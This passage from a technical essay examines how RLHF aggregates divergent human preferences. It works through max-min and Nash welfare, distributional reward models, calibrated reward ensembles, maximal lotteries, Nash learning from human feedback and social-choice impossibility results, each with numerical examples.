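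The zero could instead be each person's worst response, an option that Park and colleagues mention. Each person's utilities can then be on a separate scale, because neither the unit nor the added constant affects the result. The products of Ann's, Ben's and Cem's gains are 0 for x, 9 for y and 0 for z, so y wins. However, this choice of zero violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If we add a response worth −20 to Ann and 3 to each of the others, Ann's gains from x, y and z become 29, 24 and 21, the products become 0, 72 and 168, and z wins. A language model can always produce a worse response, so the zero depends on which responses developers include.

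Even a constant added for technical reasons can change how responses rank. *TriAlign* (2026) adds a small positive number to each social group's reward for numerical stability, then multiplies the rewards. In our example, x and z tie at 0 when we measure rewards from each person's worst response. Adding such a number before multiplying makes z beat x, because z leaves only one person at their worst and x leaves two.

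### Small groups, noisy groups and how to draw them

A common objection to max-min is that it lets a small group decide the outcome. When utility is measured relative to a refusal, max-min gives the detailed answer 29% of the time, whether patients are half of the users or 1%. At 1%, average utility is 3.14, but always giving the detailed answer would raise it to 5.95.

Supporters can reply that the rule is meant to do this, since a person's claim to help is no weaker when few others share their situation. Patients also don't get the cautious answer every time, though they would like it, because they have priority only while they are worse off than the carers.

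Those who still find this too extreme can use a milder rule, such as Park and colleagues' with α set to −1. It picks the cautious answer if the groups are equally large, but the detailed one if patients make up only 1%.

Noise is a more serious problem. If the patients chose half as precisely, their fitted rewards would be 2 and 0.5 instead of 4 and 1. If rewards are measured from a refusal, the patients' gains would look smaller, and max-min would never give the detailed answer. If rewards are measured from each group's best result, the patients' losses would look smaller, and max-min would give the detailed answer 73% of the time instead of 57%. Careless labelling can therefore make a group look worse off or easier to satisfy, depending on which outcome is set to zero.

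People who label at random could form their own group, because a reward model that scores every response the same fits their choices best. If we measure gains from a refusal, this group gains 0 whatever the policy does, like Dora earlier. As long as everyone else gains something, this group is the worst off, and max-min gives no guidance about anyone else. Leximin would solve this by moving on to the next-worst-off group. Measuring from each group's best result would also work, because this group never falls short of its best.

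The result also depends on how developers divide people into groups. Suppose the patients are two equally large groups. One values the cautious answer at 2 and the detailed answer at 3, and the other values them at 6 and −1. The patients' averages are still 4 and 1, but if we treat the two groups separately, max-min gives the detailed answer 50% of the time instead of 29%. Any group's average can hide members who are much worse off. Smaller groups reveal more of these members but leave less data for each reward model.

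Splitting a group can change the result even when its members agree. Zhong and colleagues give every party equal weight, whatever its size, and take the list of parties as given. If we counted the carers as two identical parties, Nash welfare would give the detailed answer 72% of the time instead of 42%. The split would not change the max-min result, nor the Nash welfare result if we weighted each party by its number of members.

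*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging people's preferences serves minority groups poorly. It fixes its clusters in advance and leaves adaptive clustering for future work.

A single labeller can also sway a rule based on the minimum by misreporting their view. In Park and colleagues' example, all labellers but one give two answers probabilities of 20% and 80%, while the last labeller's honest view is 60% and 40%. Taking the lowest probability for each answer and rescaling gives 33% and 67%. If the last labeller instead claims 87% and 13%, the result is the 60% and 40% they wanted, however many others disagree. Park and colleagues propose charging labellers for the effect of their answers on everyone else, as in the Clarke and Groves scheme.

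## Reward models that keep a distribution

Max-min training needs a reward for each group, but developers often don't know who gave each label. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced alongside their Borda result, works without knowing who the labelers are or which groups they belong to. The reward model gives each response a range of scores, and a wide range suggests that people disagree about it. Developers can then avoid responses whose lowest scores are very bad, which seems like a way to protect the people those responses would serve worst.

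### How the model learns a spread

In the mean-and-variance version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the scores follow a normal distribution. The chance that response a beats response b is the chance that a random score for a exceeds a random score for b:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the categorical version, the model instead outputs a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. Writing pᵢ(a) for the probability that a gets the i-th score, we have

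P(a preferred to b) = Σ pᵢ(a) pⱼ(b) over all i > j, plus half of Σ pᵢ(a) pᵢ(b)

Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible, as it does for a standard reward model.

Comparisons between just two responses can't reveal a spread, because a win rate near 50% could also mean that their mean scores are close. The model needs comparisons with several other responses. Suppose half of people love a response and half hate it, so that it wins half its comparisons against each of three others: a bad, a middling and a good response, with mean scores of −2, 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5. If the model gave the divisive response a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it would predict that this response beats the bad one 99.8% of the time and the good one 0.2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10, the predictions are 58% and 42%. These are much closer to the actual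 50%, so training widens the spread.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on artificial responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response was worth its own number to everyone. Above 0.8, it was worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the rest. The model correctly gave the responses above 0.8 wide distributions. To measure hidden disagreement across a whole dataset, the researchers use

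r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average σ²)

If r² is 1, the responses explain all the variation in scores. A lower value means more of the variation depends on information the model doesn't receive, such as who gave the label.

### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

The main experiment used an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. At first, the reward models could infer the criterion from the prompt, since most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They trained versions of Llama-2-7B on the resulting data and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response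 and one harmful one.

| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1% quantile | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
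| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The 1% quantile is the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below. In the mean-and-variance version it equals μ − 2.33σ, so a response loses 2.33 points for each point of standard deviation. Ranking by this quantile cut the error rate from 32% to 13% in the categorical version without reducing helpfulness. The mean-and-variance version improved less, getting only nine more of the 187 pairs right than the standard model. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a policy on them.

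The r² values also reflected the conflict. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together. But the categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same data, so the measured disagreement depends partly on the shape we assume for the scores.

Ranking by a low quantile penalises whichever response has the wider spread. Here that was usually the harmful one, but the rule doesn't favour harmlessness as such. If people disagreed more about refusals than about the answers, it would penalise refusals.

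### Who is in the lower tail?

When the hidden factor is the annotator's identity, a low quantile is the utility of the person at a fixed position, such as the tenth from the bottom in a group of a hundred. Common levels are therefore enough to use this rule, and max-min is its extreme case. A 10% quantile ignores how badly off the lowest 9% are, so choosing the quantile also means choosing how large a minority must be to be protected. The formula μ − 2.33σ also requires a common scale, because means and standard deviations depend on the distances between people's utilities as well as their order.

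Comparisons supply neither. The proof of Siththaranjan and colleagues' own impossibility theorem uses two populations with identical win rates, and a response's lowest utility is −1 in one and −3 in the other. The choice of response can change too:

| | Response x | Response y |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1: 80% of people | 6 | 5 |
| Population 1: the other 20% | 1 | 3 |
| Population 1: 10% quantile | 1 | 3 |
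| Population 2: 80% of people | 3 | 2 |
| Population 2: the other 20% | 4 | 6 |
| Population 2: 10% quantile | 3 | 2 |

In both populations, 80% of people gain 1 from getting x instead of y and 20% lose 2. Response x wins 80% of comparisons if people always choose what they prefer, and 61% if they follow the Bradley-Terry model with a precision of 1. But the lower tail of utilities comes from the minority in population 1 and from the majority in population 2, so comparing 10% quantiles favors y in population 1 and x in population 2. Recording who gave each label would not help, because the populations differ only by a constant added to each person's utilities, which doesn't change that person's choices.

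A distributional reward model still has to output some lower tail. With only x and y, both populations' utilities fit the data equally well, since each predicts that x wins 80% of the time. Suppose there is also a garbled response, worth 0 to everyone in population 1. In population 2, the same changes make it worth −3 to the majority and 3 to the minority, so everyone still ranks it last. But the likelihood draws the two scores in a comparison separately, as if they came from different people. Under population 2's true utilities, the model would predict that the garbled response beats y 16% of the time, because it would sometimes compare the minority's 3 for the garbled response with the majority's 2 for y. This never happens, so population 1's utilities fit better even when the people belong to population 2. The model would then pick y, although the true 10% quantile favours x.

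The separate draws therefore act as an implicit rule for comparing people's levels. If everyone agrees that a response is the worst, the model tends to score it about equally bad for everyone. This is close to setting each person's zero at their worst response, which has the problems we saw for max-min.

### Later distributional models

Zhang and colleagues, whose study of diverging preferences we met earlier, criticise the separate draws for another reason. If two responses are similar, someone who likes one will probably like the other. They therefore add a correlation ρ between the two scores, which changes the denominator to

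√(σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b))

If both standard deviations are 1 and the means differ by 0.5, the response with the higher mean wins 64% of the time when the scores are independent and 79% when ρ is 0.8. During training, the researchers set ρ in proportion to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They also use how strongly people said they preferred a response, counting a score difference below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. These thresholds are the same for everyone, so the method assumes that "slight" and "significant" mean the same thing to each annotator.

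On the MultiPref dataset, the original mean-and-variance method predicted annotators' choices with 53% accuracy, while the new version reached 66%, about the same as a standard reward model. Zhang and colleagues also gave each model two pairs, only one of which had divided annotators, and measured how often it identified that one. The original method scored 55% and the new one 62%, while the standard models they tested scored between 40% and 49%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best result on HelpSteer2 was 65%, from a model that learned the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 ratings directly. The new version of the mean-and-variance method changed both the correlation and the kind of label, so the results don't show which change mattered more.

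Even imperfect detection can help find prompts that need a closer look. Zhang and colleagues read the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and found that 21 involved a disagreement about whether to comply or refuse.

Other successors changed the shape of the distribution. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) has the model predict a fixed set of quantiles instead of a mean and variance. Wang, He and colleagues object in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) that predicted quantiles can be in the wrong order, that a normal distribution has only one peak, and that categories are coarse. Their model turns random noise into a score in ten steps. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution that can have any shape.

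The model was tested on HelpSteer2, where several people rated each response from 0 to 4, and about 24% of responses received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The average distance between the model's distribution and people's ratings was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the model beat the baseline on this measure but did slightly worse on two others. Its distribution had several separate peaks for 63% of the responses with both low and high helpfulness ratings. But this was also true for 38% of responses whose ratings were at most one point apart, so separate peaks are a weak sign of disagreement.

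Wang and colleagues also tried ranking responses by μ − 0.4σ instead of the mean. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, a much smaller improvement than the low quantile gave on jailbreaks. The jailbreak experiment combined two criteria deliberately set against each other, and such a clear conflict may be unusual.

Training on ratings doesn't solve the problem of levels, because someone who gives everything low marks will always be in the lower tail, however well the responses serve them. For data with only comparisons, Wang and colleagues make up the levels by setting targets around zero, with the chosen response always one point above the rejected one.

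### Ensembles that match the vote

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep a distribution over whole reward functions instead. Each function in the ensemble has a weight, and the weights add up to one. For every pair of responses, the functions that score y above z should have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer y to z. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

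average of (ensemble's vote share − people's vote share)² ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses sampled from the original model. For Ann, Ben and Cem, two reward functions are enough for a perfect match. One ranks the responses x, y, z and has a weight of one-third, and the other ranks them z, y, x and has a weight of two-thirds.

The main theorem shows that a small ensemble can always come close, however many people or responses there are. Imagine drawing k people at random and giving each of their reward functions a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers y to z, the ensemble's vote share is the average of k random votes, so its expected squared error is

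p(1 − p)/k ≤ 1/(4k)

This holds for every pair, so it also holds on average over pairs. At least one such ensemble must do as well as the average one, so 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, are enough. For a typical error of 10 percentage points, ε is 0.01 and 25 functions are enough, while an error of 5 points takes 100.

The proof relies on people's complete reward functions, which developers never see. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. They therefore build an approximate ensemble one function at a time, readjusting all the weights after each addition. The first function learns to match the vote shares, and each later one learns to correct the remaining errors.

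They tested this on four datasets, using Llama-3-8B and up to eight reward functions. Human annotators labelled three of the datasets, and the fourth used ten existing reward models in place of people. With two to four functions, the ensemble matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward function could, and the gains levelled off at around six functions.

This comparison favors ensembles, because a single reward function has to give its whole vote to one response. If people split 60–40, its error is at least 40 points. An equally weighted ensemble of one function and its opposite would vote 50–50 on every pair, and would beat the best single function wherever the majority is below 75%. The average majority was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2. A Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split if we use its probabilities instead of only its ranking.

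The functions differed from each other. As an illustration, the researchers picked the prompt "Is the bible based upon facts?" and had five of the functions each choose from 100 responses. One choice stressed spiritual guidance, and another said in one sentence that some people believe the stories and others see them as lessons. All five choices were cautious, and they differed more in tone and emphasis than in position.

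An ensemble might also include a reward function that almost everybody would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove such outliers at a limited cost in calibration, but the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. With an average majority of 74%, even the best single function disagrees with a random person on at least 26% of comparisons. One setting of the theorem then counts a function as an outlier only if it disagrees on more than 78% of comparisons, and removing such functions could remove up to half of the ensemble's weight. An outlier might also represent the minority the method was supposed to keep.

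Developers can also predict vote shares without reward functions. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) train a language model to output the probability p that a random person prefers the second response. For each label, the model gets a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the person preferred the second response and 0 otherwise. If 80% of people prefer the second response, an answer of 0.8 gets 0.84 on average and an answer of 1 gets 0.80. The average reward is highest when p matches the true share, even with one label per pair. Training on 50,000 pairs with one label each gave better predictions than training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each, although the ten-label data was used with a different training method. The labels came from Gemini playing randomly chosen personas, so the main test doesn't show how well the method predicts real people's votes.

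A model that predicts the vote on each pair separately may predict vote shares that no group of people with consistent rankings could produce. Each person can hold at most two of the preferences x over y, y over z, and z over x, so the three vote shares can add up to at most 200%. If the model predicted 80% for each, they would add up to 240%. An ensemble avoids this because each of its functions ranks all the responses consistently.

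### What the votes leave undecided

Pairwise calibration requires only rankings. It depends on whether a reward function scores y above z, so we could apply a different increasing function to each person's utilities without affecting the result. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because an ensemble keeps several rankings instead of combining them into one.

The method counts people without measuring how much the outcome matters to them. In the earlier example where 30% of people lose from a new option, a calibrated ensemble votes 70–30 for it if everyone chooses without noise, however large the loss. With noisy choices, the ensemble can also show disagreement where there is none. If everyone mildly prefers A and picks it seven times in ten, 30% of the ensemble's weight will go to functions that score B higher, although nobody prefers B.

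Developers could show users several responses or models from the ensemble, but to give a single response they still have to choose an aggregation rule. They can't average the functions' scores or take a low quantile of them, because calibration fixes only the order of each function's scores. Even counting first choices may not give a definite answer. In the earlier best-of-three example, two populations tied on every pair but had different favourites. An ensemble built from the second population is therefore perfectly calibrated for the first, although half of its functions would choose a response that is nobody's favourite in the first population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking people for rankings or for their favourite of several responses.

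Some rules, such as Copeland, give the same answer for every perfectly calibrated ensemble because they use only the vote shares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that award points for each place in a person's ranking, only Borda has this property. So if developers build a perfectly calibrated ensemble and pick the Borda winner, they get the response that an ideal standard reward model would have ranked first anyway.

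### Disagreement or too little data?

A wide spread of scores may also mean that the reward model has too little data. More labels would reduce this uncertainty, which is often called epistemic. Disagreement between people would remain no matter how many labels developers collected, and researchers usually class it as aleatoric uncertainty. Distributional preference learning is meant to capture only aleatoric uncertainty, but a trained model can mix the two. When Wang and colleagues let their model skip the 30% of maths questions where it was least certain, its accuracy at picking correct answers rose from 51% to 57%. These questions have right answers, so the uncertainty is very unlikely to come from differences in taste.

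A common way to separate the two is to train several reward models on the same task and compare their predictions. Write H for entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. Then

model uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose two models predict the chance that people prefer y to z:

| Predictions | H of the average | Average H | Model uncertainty |
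|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

In the first case, both models predict even odds, and more data would probably not change that. In the second, each model makes a confident prediction but the predictions conflict, so more labels should help. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles like this are the most common way to measure uncertainty in reward models. But the functions in a pairwise calibrated ensemble are supposed to disagree, because they represent different people.

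Uncertainty from limited data and disagreement between people should be handled differently. Liu and colleagues, who model differences in annotators' precision, choose the response with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward. The penalty for uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, and with unlimited data the method picks the response with the highest reward. Ranking by a low quantile looks similar, but it penalises disagreement, and that penalty remains however much data developers collect. If developers confuse the two, they may penalise a response that suits a small group just because few members of that group have labelled anything similar.

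Several 2026 papers try to separate model uncertainty from disagreement among people. *AERO* (2026) uses the average entropy in the formula above to filter out ambiguous pairs during training, though it describes its measures as proxies. Filtering saves labels, but it may also remove the pairs on which people really disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures model uncertainty by the spread across several networks and disagreement by the spread across repeated human ratings of the same item, and lowers the score for both. Lowering the score makes sense for model uncertainty, but doing so for disagreement also penalizes responses that some people like very much.

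A model's confidence in its own answer may be a poor guide to how much people disagree. In a study of content moderation, *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) breaks a judgment into several questions and finds that the spread of the answers reflects human disagreement that the confidence of a single answer does not.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) defines a judge's error as the distance between its prediction and the real distribution of labels in a pool of annotators. A judge that predicts 50–50 for an evenly split pool makes no error, so there is no reason to ask an expert for another label. But the paper models only the pool as a whole, so its method can't distinguish a firmly divided pool from one whose members all choose at random. To distinguish them, developers would need more than one answer from each person, as with the two populations that differed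 on summary length.

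## Rules that need only rankings

An ensemble of reward functions can match people's votes on every pair of responses, but developers still need a rule that turns those votes into a policy. They could accept that nothing can be compared between people and choose a rule that uses only each person's ranking of the responses. Any such rule breaks at least one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

### Maximal lotteries

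The majority margin of one response over another is the share of people who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. In Mishra's example, 30% of people rank three outputs A, B, C, while 45% rank them B, C, A and 25% rank them C, A, B. These are the margins in percentage points:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +10 | −40 |
| B | −10 | 0 | +50 |
| C | +40 | −50 | 0 |

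Whichever output we pick, a majority would rather have one of the others. Suppose two players each name an output without seeing the other's choice, and each scores the margin by which people prefer their output to their opponent's. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always names the same output will lose to anyone who notices, so the safe strategy is to choose at random.

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities whose expected margin is at least zero against every output. Here it gives A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%:

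- against A: 0.4 × (−10) + 0.1 × 40 = 0
- against B: 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 0
- against C: 0.5 × (−40) + 0.4 × 50 = 0

When three outputs form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one maximal lottery exists for any finite number of outputs. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras and say that Peter Fishburn later developed it.

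The maximal lottery does not represent people in proportion to their numbers. It gives A the highest probability, even though A has the lowest Borda score, because only C beats A and C loses badly to B. Picking a person at random and using their favourite would instead give A 30% of the time, B 45% and C 25%.

If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the lottery always picks blue. Borda picks red, which wins seven individual comparisons to blue's six. If we remove green, Borda switches to blue.

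Red wins under Borda. Someone who values compromise could reasonably prefer red, because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, however, find the result counterintuitive.

The lottery can also change suddenly. If A's lead over B in Mishra's example shrinks towards zero while the other margins stay the same, B's probability rises from 40% to about 44%. As soon as B has any lead over A, it beats both other outputs and its probability jumps to 100%.

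### Nash learning from human feedback

We can't list every response a language model might give, so we can't write out the whole table of margins. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead play the game between policies. They look for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a response from π to one from π′. For a single prompt with no KL penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this still holds when some people are indifferent, as long as those people choose at random.

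The training has three steps:

1. Train a preference model that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first.
2. For each prompt, draw one response from the current policy and another from an opponent.
3. Reward the first response by its predicted chance of winning, minus a half and minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

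What the policy learns depends on its opponent. If it always plays the starting model, it learns to give the response with the highest win rate against that model, which is the Borda winner when the alternatives also come from that model. If it plays only itself, it can cycle from A to C to B and back to A.

Munos and colleagues use an opponent between these two, whose probabilities are proportional to

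(current policy)^(1−b) × (starting model)^b

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes b as a trade-off between self-play (b = 0) and playing against a fixed policy (b = 1). For a simplified version that adjusts each response's probability directly, Munos and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the solution of the game with the KL penalty. After T steps, its KL divergence from the solution is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Many older methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges, and storing that many language models would take a lot of storage space.

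The researchers tested the method on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. Values of b from 0.125 to 0.375 worked best. With b at 0.125, PaLM 2 preferred the new policy's summaries to those of a standard RLHF policy 60% of the time. A policy trained only against the starting model won 15% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy. The researchers caution that this is not a fair test of Nash learning against RLHF, because the two methods relied on different learned models. We also can't learn much from a single AI judge about how either method handles disagreement between people.

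The KL penalty makes the policy less extreme. If 70% of people prefer A to B and the starting model gives both equally often, the trained policy gives A with probability σ(0.2/τ). When τ is 0.1, this is 88%, compared with more than 99.9% for the standard method. The same τ is not really equivalent in the two methods, though, because rewards can exceed 1 and win probabilities cannot.

Developers can also use the idea behind Nash learning without retraining a model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) draws several responses to a prompt, compares every pair and computes the best mixture of the responses. With 32 responses, this takes 496 comparisons, whereas scoring them with a reward model would take only 32 scores. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning to diffusion models, which generate images.

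### Which of Arrow's conditions it gives up

Maximal lotteries treat everyone alike and never choose a response if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that including exact copies of a response does not affect the others, and that the rule meets a version of independence designed for lotteries.

They tested some of these properties by training Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons to name a favourite colour. In the five-person example, the model answered red nearly every time after standard RLHF, and blue after a form of Nash learning. In a symmetrical cycle, RLHF led it to answer with one arbitrary colour, while Nash learning led it to give each colour about a third of the time. The Nash method read the vote shares directly from the data, so the experiment shows that training can find the right mixture of three words,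 but not that the method works when a preference model has to predict votes on new text.

Maximal lotteries drop the requirement of a consistent social ranking. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) defines society as preferring one lottery to another if, when a response is drawn from each, a random person is more likely to prefer the first lottery's response. This preference can be circular, as it is for A, B and C.

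This may matter little for training a policy, because the policy needs only a best lottery and one always exists. But we can no longer give each response a score that explains the result or produce a complete ranking for a leaderboard.

Brandl and Brandt prove that this is the only rule that meets anonymity, the Pareto condition and independence in their framework. The proof also assumes that each person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give them the better response. Ann's utilities for x, y and z are 9, 4 and 1. A lottery with a 40% chance of x and a 60% chance of z has an expected utility of 4.2 for her, slightly more than the 4 she gets from y. But under this assumption she prefers y, because y is better than the lottery's result 60% of the time. Ann's ranking of the responses therefore determines her preferences between lotteries, regardless of how much better x is for her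 than y.

Brandl and Brandt show that if people instead rank lotteries by expected utility, no rule can meet the conditions unless each person sees only two levels of quality.

Their version of independence also lets C affect how often the policy gives B, although society's preference between A and B depends only on how people rank those two. If we remove C from Mishra's example, A beats B by 55% to 45%, so B's probability falls from 40% to zero.

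Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy of a response can also change the lottery, however close the copy is. For example, suppose y beats z with 50.1% of the vote. A rewording of z that wins over two more people in a thousand would beat y. If it also beats the original z, the lottery always picks it.

### A mild majority against a strongly affected minority

If Ann, Ben and Cem always choose what they prefer, the maximal lottery picks z every time, because two of the three prefer z to each alternative. With z instead of x, Ann loses 8 and the others gain 6 in total. The lottery would still pick z if x were worth 900 to Ann. In the earlier example, it would also pick the new option that harms 30% of people, however large their loss.

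Supporters can reply that we must accept this drawback to avoid comparisons that people could dispute. Nobody gains influence by claiming to care more than others, and the result does not depend on where we set the zero or unit of anyone's utility scale. If comparisons between people are meaningless, as Robbins thought, there is no fact about whether Ann loses more, so the rule does not leave one out.

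The rule counts one person's preference between two responses as much as another's. Brandl and Brandt call it "pairwise utilitarianism" because it adds up a score of +1 or −1 from each person for each pair. But these equal scores follow from Brandl and Brandt's conditions and don't require us to believe that everyone has the same amount at stake, so we can defend them as giving people equal influence.

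This defence is most convincing when we have no good evidence about what people have at stake. It is much weaker in Pearce's example, where four children want one more toy, the fifth needs medical treatment, and the maximal lottery selects the toy.

When choices are noisy, Nash learning takes some account of how much people care. The preference model predicts how often people choose a response, so a person who picks z 73% of the time contributes 0.73 of a vote to z. If Ann, Ben and Cem follow the Bradley-Terry model with a precision of 1, z still wins, though it beats y with only 50.3% of the vote. At half that precision, y beats both other responses, and at a quarter of it, x does. This sensitivity to intensity lets Nash learning reach the lowest possible distortion. But it also means that the method adds up people's choice probabilities, as the standard reward model does.

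### Ranking whole policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) try to avoid comparing rewards between people while using more than each person's rankings of individual responses. They object to adding up people's rewards because the result depends on the unit in which each person's rewards are measured, which is unknown. Instead, for a given policy, they measure the share of all possible policies that each person likes less.

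To measure this share, they represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The policies then form a solid shape, and the share is a fraction of its volume. With one prompt and three responses, x, y and z, the shape is a triangle, and each corner is the policy that always gives one of those responses.

Suppose we rescale a person's utilities so that their worst response is worth 0, their middle one m and their best 1. For a policy with an average utility of v, the share of policies they like less is

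- v²/m if v is at most m
- 1 − (1 − v)²/(1 − m) if v is at least m

These are the shares for Ann, Ben and Cem:

| | Always x | Always y | Always z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Ben | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Cem | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Total | 100% | 162.5% | 200% |

In Alamdari and colleagues' version of Borda, the policy with the highest total wins. Here that policy always gives z.

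They also propose a fairness rule that maximises the lowest share. For Ann, Ben and Cem, the best policy gives x 27% of the time, y 45% and z 28%, and each person prefers it to about half of all policies. They prove that some policy always gives everyone a share of at least 1/e, or about 37%. The proof uses the policy at the centre of the shape, since any flat cut through the centre leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. In our triangle, this policy gives each response equally often and guarantees everyone a share of at least 44%.

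The shares act as a hidden common scale. The totals in the table match those we got by giving everyone's utilities an equal range. Ann's m is 3/8, and the share for her middle response is also 3/8. The Borda version adds one person's percentage points to another's, which requires a common unit, and the fairness rule compares people's shares to find the lowest, which requires common levels.

Alamdari and colleagues call their approach ordinal because it uses each person's ranking of policies. But these policies are lotteries over responses, so ranking all of them reveals strength of preference. The method therefore needs each person's utilities on a separate scale, not just their rankings of responses. It avoids Sen's impossibility result by giving up independence, as equal ranges do.

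The scale also depends on how we count policies. If we add an exact copy of z as a fourth response, more of the possible policies are bad for Ann and good for Ben. Ann's share for y rises from 37.5% to 61%, while Ben's falls from 75% to 56%, although neither person's preferences have changed. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a separate response, as with the correction for near-copies in standard reward models.

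In a simulation, researchers tested policies for choosing which of five warehouses to monitor for safety problems. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, maximising the sum of rewards gave a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means perfect equality. Maximising the lowest share gave 0.02. But the researchers calculated the index after rescaling everyone's rewards to the same range, which assumes that each person's full range is equally important. They also gave people penalties of different sizes at random. If those sizes reflected real harm, it was right for the sum to give some people more weight.

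### Restricting preferences

Majority voting can avoid Arrow's impossibility if people disagree only about how long a response should be. If they also disagree about a second feature, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose we measure length and technical detail from 0 to 4. Response A is at (0, 0), B at (4, 0) and C at (0, 4). Three people have ideals at (1, 0), (3, 2.5) and (0, 3), and each prefers whichever response is closest to their ideal. They rank the responses A, B, C, then B, C, A, and C, A, B, so a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Brandl and Brandt quote a 2011 survey in which Michel Le Breton and John Weymark conclude that the restrictions economists usually consider solve the problem only when the options lie along a single dimension.

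The impossibility also disappears if each person simply finds a response acceptable or unacceptable. The margin between two responses is then the difference in their approval rates, so margins cannot form a cycle and the response with the most approvals wins. Chua and colleagues collected such labels in Malaysia. But approval rates don't show that one person who rejects a response may have much more to lose from it than another who rejects it.

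Another possibility is to restrict the rankings that a trained model can adopt. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) studies this case for procedures that learn from a sample of people's judgments. Qiu calls the order "u above v" privileged if the model can always adopt it, meaning that whenever a permitted result ranks v above u, swapping the two gives another permitted result. We can draw an arrow from u to v for each privileged order.

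Qiu proves that the impossibility returns if, for even one prompt, the arrows form a loop through at least three responses. No procedure can then meet versions of the Pareto condition and independence and also settle on a clear answer as the sample grows. This happens because we can follow the arrows around the loop to swap any two of its responses in either direction, so the model can rank them in any order, as in Arrow's original problem.

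In one of Qiu's examples, a jury must not punish a $5,000 burglary more harshly than a $50,000 one. For the smaller burglary, the jury can always move a milder sentence above a harsher one in its ranking, but not always the reverse. The arrows run from acquittal to community service to prison without forming a loop. The same could be true of a language model that must not treat a mild request more strictly than a dangerous one.

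Qiu's result in the other direction is weaker. If a pattern of arrows has no such loop, a suitable procedure exists for at least one set of permitted results that allows all those arrows. Whether one exists for every such set is an open question.

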